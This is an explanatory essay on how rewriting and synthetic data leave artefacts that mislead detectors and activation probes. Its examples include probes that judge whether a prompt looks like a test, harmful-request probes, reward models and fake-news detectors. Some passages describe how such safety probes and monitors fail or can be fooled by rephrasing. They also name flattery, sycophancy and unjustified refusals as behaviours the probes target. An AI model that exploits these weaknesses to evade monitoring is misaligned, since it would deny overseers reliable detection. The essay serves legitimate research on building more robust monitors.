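The standard probe responded to format, not tone. After DeepSeek rewrote the requests in academic language but kept their format, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

It is less clear that the probe was wrong. Few people phrase a request to a chatbot as a question with four lettered options, so the rewriting may have removed most signs of ordinary use along with the ordinary format. These prompts are labelled "deployment" because of where they came from. Similarly, the opening line of a conversation may contain no hint that it comes from a benchmark. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the groups only approximate what they represent.

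The paired probe could also be using DeepSeek's style as a shortcut, because DeepSeek wrote all the user requests in benchmark format and none of the original benchmark questions. Subject matter could also distinguish the dialogue benchmark. The test prompts came from the same four groups, so the high scores don't show that the probe learned what Devbunova calls context. Having DeepSeek rewrite the benchmark questions too would remove the style shortcut.

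Test rewrites can also contain artefacts that greatly change a probe's results. In an early version, DeepSeek sometimes filled in an answer to the multiple-choice question, and the standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of the prompts as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe classified 94% to 95% as tests.

### Removing the cues or removing the behaviour

If a detector relies on a few telltale words, deleting them should lower its score. But the deletion may also remove the behaviour, and then even a perfect detector's score would fall. "What a magnificent letter!" is still a compliment without "magnificent", but a reply with every word of praise deleted is no longer flattering. Researchers therefore need people to rate the edited texts for the behaviour before concluding that the detector relies on the deleted words.

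*The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC for probes that detect malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label.

If the deleted words were ones such as "steal", some of the requests may no longer have been malicious. That alone would not explain the result, because a detector that cannot tell the two classes apart should score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the remaining text still separated the classes, but in the opposite direction. Perhaps the deletions changed malicious requests more than harmless ones and made them look unusually innocent. The paper's second test avoids this problem by comparing malicious and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary, and it exposed further weaknesses in ordinary probes.

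Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, did the reverse. They used GPT-4o to remove the harm from malicious requests while keeping the sentence structure and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". This experiment is easier to interpret, because a probe that detects harm should classify the new requests as harmless. Probes on three models classified only 8% to 37% of them as harmless, depending on the model and data, although the probes had been at least 98.6% accurate on the original sets.

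When GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless requests to change their form, the probes classified between 82.7% and 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of instructions. Accuracy could also have recovered because the probes tended to classify any unfamiliar text as harmless. On Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained on one set of malicious requests classified only 0.4% of the requests in AdvBench, another malicious set, as malicious. Paraphrasing the harmful originals as well would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the probe classified those as harmless too, its accuracy on the harmless paraphrases would be very weak evidence that it had learned phrasing.

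Some probes do better than this. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that use a model's activations to predict which capabilities a query requires, on 220 queries with misleading wording. On the aspect each query targeted, the probes were right 79.09% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used word sequences or sentence embeddings. The misleading wording did not change the capabilities a query required, which is the property the probes were meant to detect.

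### Changes in the score that don't change the label

A rewrite can move a model's score without moving it across the cut-off. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) found this in 11 models that judge whether a table or figure supports a scientific claim. Each claim came with two pieces of evidence, the original and an altered version that refuted it. A language model rewrote the claims for purposes such as correcting grammar, impressing reviewers or sounding more cautious, and in other versions it inserted a single word. The researchers ran each judgement ten times and used the share of "support" verdicts as the score.

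Accuracy mostly stayed the same, but the cautious rewrites raised the average score in all 11 models, by 0.018 to 0.062 with supporting evidence and by 0.024 to 0.090 with refuting evidence. Inserting just one hedging word raised the score with refuting evidence in every model, by 0.014 to 0.037. Few verdicts changed because most scores were already close to 0 or 1. A detector with five levels has four boundaries, so shifts of this size could change more of its labels.

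These shifts are errors only if the rewritten claims kept their original meaning. "Approximately 46.6%" fits more results than "46.6%", so a verifier should accept it more readily. Some prompts made such changes likely by asking the model to soften strong claims without altering the facts. Wu and colleagues therefore flagged rewrites that put a hedge just before a number, unit or comparison, including 26.3% of the cautious rewrites. When they rechecked one model without the flagged rewrites, the shifts were almost as large.

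Four of the researchers also rated a sample of rewrites from four of the conditions, without knowing which condition each came from. They judged the meaning unchanged in 81.8% of their 391 ratings. The figure was 78.1% for the cautious rewrites, even though the sample excluded the flagged ones.

The agreement between raters looks poor by one measure and good by another. For the 109 claims with two ratings, the raters agreed on 78.9%, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 but a Gwet's AC1 of 0.71. Both have the form

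(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 define chance agreement differently. In these ratings, 83% of judgements were "unchanged". For kappa, chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each answered "unchanged" at random 83% of the time, which is 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72. AC1 uses 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.28.

The percentages imply that both raters found a change of meaning in 7 claims and only one of them did in 23. They agreed that most rewrites were harmless, but they seldom agreed on which ones changed the meaning. This level of agreement may be good enough for judging the average rewrite, but it is a poor basis for removing bad rewrites from a test set. The result would depend heavily on who did the rating, since one rater found a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%.

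### Text from another rewriter and text from people

Each check so far either tests for a suspected artefact or depends on a rewriter. A transfer test can reveal a problem nobody suspected, although it may not identify the cause.

The easier version keeps the source documents and the prompt but uses another company's model as the rewriter. If the detector does much worse, it may have learned a habit of the first rewriter. The second rewriter may also have missed the requested levels more often, so people need to rate its texts to check. In a check by Wu and colleagues with a second rewriter, cautious wording had about the same effect as with the first. Rewrites meant to impress reviewers lowered the score with refuting evidence by 0.021 with the first rewriter but only 0.003 with the second, so that effect may have come partly from the first rewriter.

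Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a detector could rely on changes that both rewriters tend to make, such as adding commas and using longer words.

Only human text removes these shared habits. It also changes the subjects, the length and the ways people flatter, so a lower score has more possible causes. The test set needs examples with and without the behaviour, preferably from the same source. The probe that missed nearly all the harmful requests in AdvBench would have seemed fairly accurate if tested only on harmless ones, since it wrongly flagged just 5.4% of one such set. But it flagged only 0.4% of the harmful requests, so a different cut-off might not have helped much.

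A test built without a language model can still be flawed. Habibullah and colleagues built one by using a computer algebra program to make small edits to 1,107 problems. Some edits preserved the meaning and others changed it. BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, got 72.3% right, compared with 60.5% for the recipe model, because the correct documents had kept most of the original wording. Human test sets are also often small. The set of 125 same-language duplicates, for example, could reliably detect only differences of about 12 to 14 points or more.

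The two kinds of transfer test are more informative together. These invented AUROCs are for separating level 0 from level 4:

| Same rewriter, new sources | Another rewriter | Human text | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | The detector has learned mostly the behaviour |
| 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.77 | It relies on a habit of the first rewriter |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.72 | It relies on habits that language models share, or people flatter differently |

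A researcher could separate the two explanations in the last row by asking people to write level 0 and level 4 versions of some held-out source documents, using the same definitions as the rewriter. These versions would have the same subjects and requested levels, but not the language model's style. If the detector does well on them and badly on flattery from real conversations, the rewriter's style is probably not the main problem, and the definitions or source documents may not cover the ways people usually flatter.

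## What reduces the artefacts, and what does it cost?

Researchers can reduce an artefact by changing how the rewriter works, or by adding text in which the artefact isn't correlated with the label. No remedy removes every kind of artefact. In the table, a "step" is an artefact that separates the untouched source from all the rewrites, and a "slope" is one that grows with the level.

| Remedy | Effect on a step | Effect on a slope | Main cost |
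|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting every level, including level 0 | Removes it, if level 0 changes as much as the others | None | The corpus loses its untouched text |
| Matching length | Removes it for length only | Removes it for length only | Some behaviours need more words |
| Small edits | Weakens it | Weakens it | Strong levels are hard to reach |
| Restyled versions with the same label | Weakens it | Weakens it | Restyling can change the level |
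| Several rewriters and prompts | Weakens habits the rewriters don't share | Weakens habits the rewriters don't share | Their levels may not match |
| Real text at several levels | Weakens it | Weakens it | Strong real examples are scarce |

Most of the relevant experiments used two classes, and several used text that a model wrote from scratch. These experiments can show that a remedy works, but not how much it would help a graded corpus.

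### Rewriting every level

Having the rewriter produce level 0 as well removes the sudden jump in artefacts between level 0 and the other levels, but takes one extra request per source. The artefacts still change with level, and that change can even get steeper, as it did for length in the invented corpus of 2,000 replies.

The rewriter may also copy a text that is already at level 0. One untested solution is to rephrase every source with a plain prompt, then make all five levels from the rephrased text. Even a copied level 0 would then have most of the rewriter's habits. The untouched sources would still help with testing, since a detector that has learned to detect flattery should give each source about the same score as its level 0 rewrite.

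### Matching length

Telling the rewriter how many sentences to write can control length well, as it did for Prometheus, but the rewriter must then choose what to leave out or add. At 12 words, the length of the level 0 bakery reply, a level 4 reply might be "What a magnificent letter! Such rare talent! Cut the second paragraph, though." This no longer explains the cut, so a detector could learn to associate missing reasons with flattery. Stretching the level 0 reply to 41 words would cause the opposite problem, because the rewriter would have to add advice or explanation.

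Discarding texts until the lengths match across levels can still leave a length difference between replies from the same source. Suppose lengths at levels 0 and 4 follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 50 words, and each level 4 reply is exactly 32 words longer than the level 0 reply from the same source. Making the two distributions equal means discarding about a quarter of the texts at each level. Length then no longer predicts the level across the corpus, but the level 4 reply is still 32 words longer in every surviving pair.

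### Small edits

Small edits leave less room for the rewriter's habits, and a program can sometimes check the edits. But clean edits don't guarantee a good model. Habibullah and colleagues trained a retriever on computer-verified edits, and it did not do well at finding real duplicates.

Tight limits also restrict how strongly a text can show the behaviour. Changing "clear" to "superb" makes the level 0 bakery reply slightly more flattering, but no one-word change can produce a reply in which praise displaces the advice. If the researcher allows more changes at higher levels, the amount of rewriting rises with the level, and the traces it leaves may increase too.

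*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that uses targeted edits to train reward models. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as accuracy, then rewrites the answer to be better or worse in one of them, changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

Other properties can still change, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore also pairs the two versions with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, because neither answers it. If their scores differ by Δ, the loss for a tie is

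−½[ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

This is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. (The paper's formula for the total loss has an extra minus sign before this term, which would reward unequal scores and is presumably a misprint.)

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, Crome raised the average accuracy of a model based on Gemma 2 9B from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome's average was always higher than RRM's, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. It did slightly worse on ordinary chat in five of the six cases, and worse on difficult chat in three.

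The ties seem to help, since every version of Crome that included any kind of tie did better than the version with targeted edits alone. However, the reward models remained sensitive to superficial changes. When Srivastava and colleagues altered the test answers in ways that should preserve their meaning, Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8% of its original value, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

The unrelated question works because quality depends on what the user asked. For example, an accurate explanation of tides is useless as an answer about tax. The same method could help with a corpus about relevance, but would hardly help with one about flattery or toxicity, since a response like "What a magnificent letter!" is still praise after a question about tax.

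### Changing the style but keeping the label

Older research on fake news used restyled articles to stop detectors from relying on tone. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite each training article, real or fake, in both a sober and a sensational tone. They trained their detector, SheepDog, to classify the original correctly and to give both rewrites the same prediction.

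They tested SheepDog on original articles and on articles that GPT-3.5 had restyled to mislead, making real news read like tabloid stories and fake news like mainstream reports. The table gives macro-F1 on three datasets. SheepDog is built on the language model RoBERTa.

| Detector | Test articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Untouched | 87.4 | 74.1 | 82.1 |
| SheepDog | Untouched | 88.4 | 75.8 | 93.0 |
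| RoBERTa | Restyled | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog | Restyled | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |
| SheepDog without training rewrites | Restyled | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |

Almost all of the improvement on restyled articles came from training on the rewrites. SheepDog also learns to predict why a fake article is unreliable, but removing that part lowered its score by less than one point. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the restyled tests, so the detector may have benefited from training on that model's style. The unrestyled articles don't have this problem. SheepDog's largest gain on them was on LUN, whose test articles came from publishers absent from the training data.

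Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, searched for restyling prompts instead of using fixed tones. In each round of training, a language model proposes new prompts based on how well earlier ones confused the detector. The method, AdStyle, favours prompts that bring the detector's AUROC close to 0.5, preserve the meaning of the articles and differ from one another. The researchers report better results than existing detectors on both restyled and untouched articles.

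Restyling suits fake news because a false claim about a cancer cure is false in any tone. Flattery is partly a matter of tone, so a prompt that asks for flat, neutral language might remove it. Even a perfect detector's AUROC would then fall to 0.5, and AdStyle's search could wrongly select the prompt as useful. Checking that the advice still means the same might not catch the error, so for a graded corpus someone has to rate the level again after restyling. If that is done, the method could still vary formality or sentence length, much as Kumar's four added styles helped deception probes handle unfamiliar styles.

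### Covering more kinds of text

A detector can also fail because its training data covers too few situations. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations from scratch. The tests used 6,462 conversations in 14 sets, one for each kind of conversation. For instruction following, one kind involves refusing a harmless question and another contradicting a document that the user supplied.

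Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 examples and fitted a curve to their AUROC:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^−k)

Here n is the number of examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k is the curve's steepness. At n = m, the probe has made half its total gain, so Checkervarty calls m the half-gain size. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following.

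To explain the difference, Checkervarty compared probes trained on one kind of conversation, on all kinds mixed, and on all the other kinds. Three measures summarise the results:

- R is the half-gain size with mixed data divided by the half-gain size with data of the tested kind alone.
- G is the share of the mixed data's gain that remains after removing the tested kind.
- T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others within the same data.

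The table gives medians for generated training data. Because they are medians, R isn't exactly the ratio of the two columns before it.

| Behaviour | Half-gain size, one kind | Half-gain size, mixed | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Following an instruction | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

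A probe needs about ten examples to learn a single kind of any of the three behaviours. Examples of one high-stakes situation also help it recognise other high-stakes situations, but a probe that has learned to spot unjustified refusals still needs examples of contradicted documents. This difference in coverage accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size, on a logarithmic scale, between instruction following and the other two behaviours. The share is 66% when the training data comes from the same sources as the tests.

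For flattery, the kinds might include praising the work, praising the person and keeping quiet about faults. A researcher could train a probe on each kind, test it on the others to measure T, and use Checkervarty's estimate for K kinds:

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

With three kinds and a T of 0.75, R is about 2, so the mixed corpus needs roughly twice as many examples as one kind would. The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 test sets when the training data came from the same sources as the tests, but for only 8 of 13 when the data was generated. For instruction following, the estimate of R from generated data is 3, well below the measured 5.3.

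Traces left by the generators may be part of the reason. On the test sets, the transfer scores of probes trained on generated data fell from 0.98 to 0.80 for high-stakes situations, from 0.86 to 0.73 for harmful replies, and from 0.80 to 0.66 for instruction following. Probes trained on data from the same sources as the tests showed no such drop. If a generator leaves similar traces in all its positive examples, T will be too high and a researcher will collect too little data. The generated examples may also be clearer, which would have the same effect.

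### Several rewriters and prompts

Using several rewriters should dilute each one's habits. Checkervarty tested this by pooling sets of 50 conversations from the four generators. For high-stakes situations, average AUROC rose from 0.838 with one generator to 0.939 with all four. The pooled set was four times as large, but size alone doesn't explain the gain, since no single generator given the same kind of prompt exceeded 0.900 even with 590 examples.

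Pooling made little difference for harmful replies. For instruction following, the pooled data did worse than Llama 3.3 70B's data alone on four of the six test sets. Pooling may also make the levels in a graded corpus inconsistent, since one model's level 3 may be another's level 2. If a single model rewrites each source at every level, the choice of model at least can't predict the level.

Varying the prompt takes fewer resources, and in SheepDog it mostly protected against a bad choice of prompt. On the restyled LUN articles, rewrites in a "sensational" tone gave F1 scores of 86.2 and 85.6, depending on which sober tone they were paired with, while "emotionally triggering" rewrites gave 77.4 and 76.8. Choosing at random among the prompts gave 85.6, which is far above the lowest scores but does not beat the best one.

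Deleting the examples with the most telltale words, as McKenzie and colleagues did, may help less than it seems to. Checkervarty applied such a filter to 43 sets of examples that language models had written to fool the probes, and the average AUROC changed by −0.0001 ± 0.0024.

### Steering a model to write the examples

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested steering as an alternative to prompting for a behaviour. They built steering vectors from 128 pairs of examples for each of four concepts: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a supplied document. They steered OLMo 2 7B towards each concept and replaced the positive examples in existing datasets with its replies. They then trained Mistral 7B on these datasets to detect the concept and tested it on unsteered examples.

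The best steered data produced a better detector than prompted data on three of the four concepts, all except toxicity. This comparison favours steering because it uses the best of 28 steering configurations for each concept but only one prompting run. Only 29 of the 112 configurations that steered every layer beat prompting. In a smaller test on unfaithfulness that steered one layer at a time, 12 of 24 configurations beat prompting.

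Stronger steering made the behaviour more obvious but the text less coherent, and it reduced diversity across replies in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept. Reply length mostly fell in the 7B model and rose in a 32B one. The negative examples were the original replies, so any of these changes could help the detector predict the label.

Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing a configuration by the harmonic mean of success (how clearly the behaviour appears), coherence and diversity:

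3 / (1/S + 1/C + 1/D)

One low score pulls this mean down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.25, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63.

The evidence for including diversity in the formula is suggestive at best. For unfaithfulness with all layers steered, success correlated with the detector's AUROC at −0.57, so the most obvious examples tended to make the worst training data. The harmonic mean of success and coherence correlated at −0.05, and including diversity raised this to between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the measure. With 28 configurations, even 0.27 is compatible with no relationship, and coherence alone did better, at 0.60. The three-part mean did much better in the one-layer test, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65, but that test covered only one concept and one steering method.

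### Mixing in real text

Real text weakens an artefact most reliably if it appears at both high and low levels. The earlier example with behaviour b and style s gives an idea of how much is needed. Suppose a share f of the texts at both the top and bottom levels are real, and style is unrelated to the level in those texts. The best linear rule by least squares is then b + ws, where

w = 2(1 − f) / (1 + 4f(1 − f))

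| Share of real text | Weight on style | Accuracy on real text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 67.3% |
| 10% | 1.32 | 72.7% |
| 25% | 0.86 | 77.6% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 81.4% |
| 100% | 0 | 84.1% |

Even 10% helps noticeably, but researchers often turn to rewriting because they have almost no real examples of the behaviour. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested this with 1 to 10 real spam emails, using GPT-4o-mini to write more. For the five best types of probe, upsampling the spam by a factor of two raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real spam emails. Factors of 10 and 20 made the probes worse, especially with very few real examples.

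Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes were learning GPT-4o-mini's style. This is plausible because the model wrote only spam, so its style predicted the label. But some of the synthetic emails were nearly identical, and training on many near-copies could harm the probes similarly. Having GPT-4o-mini write ordinary emails as well would help separate the two explanations.

Real negative examples are easier to find, and they helped too. Training on 1 to 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary emails raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 over training on equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the advantage disappeared.

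A few real positives can improve a detector a lot if they resemble the text it will run on. In Checkervarty's study, probes trained on data of the right kind from the same sources as the tests approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, with half of the gain coming within 9 to 17 examples. Probes trained on generated data of the same kind levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96 as more was added.

### Combining remedies

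Some remedies interfere with others. If a researcher rewrites every level and then adds real text only at level 0, the step between level 0 and the other levels returns. Restyling the finished versions runs them through the rewriter again, which may add more of its artefacts. Keeping edits small and length fixed is especially hard when the flattery is heavy, because each added compliment has to replace some of the advice.

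For behaviours that need more words, adding counterexamples may work better than matching length. The researcher keeps the long flattering replies, then adds long plain replies and short flattering ones until length no longer predicts the level. In the bakery set, a long plain reply could explain how to reorganise the letter. But the extra replies need varied content, or the detector may learn to associate detailed advice with a lack of flattery.
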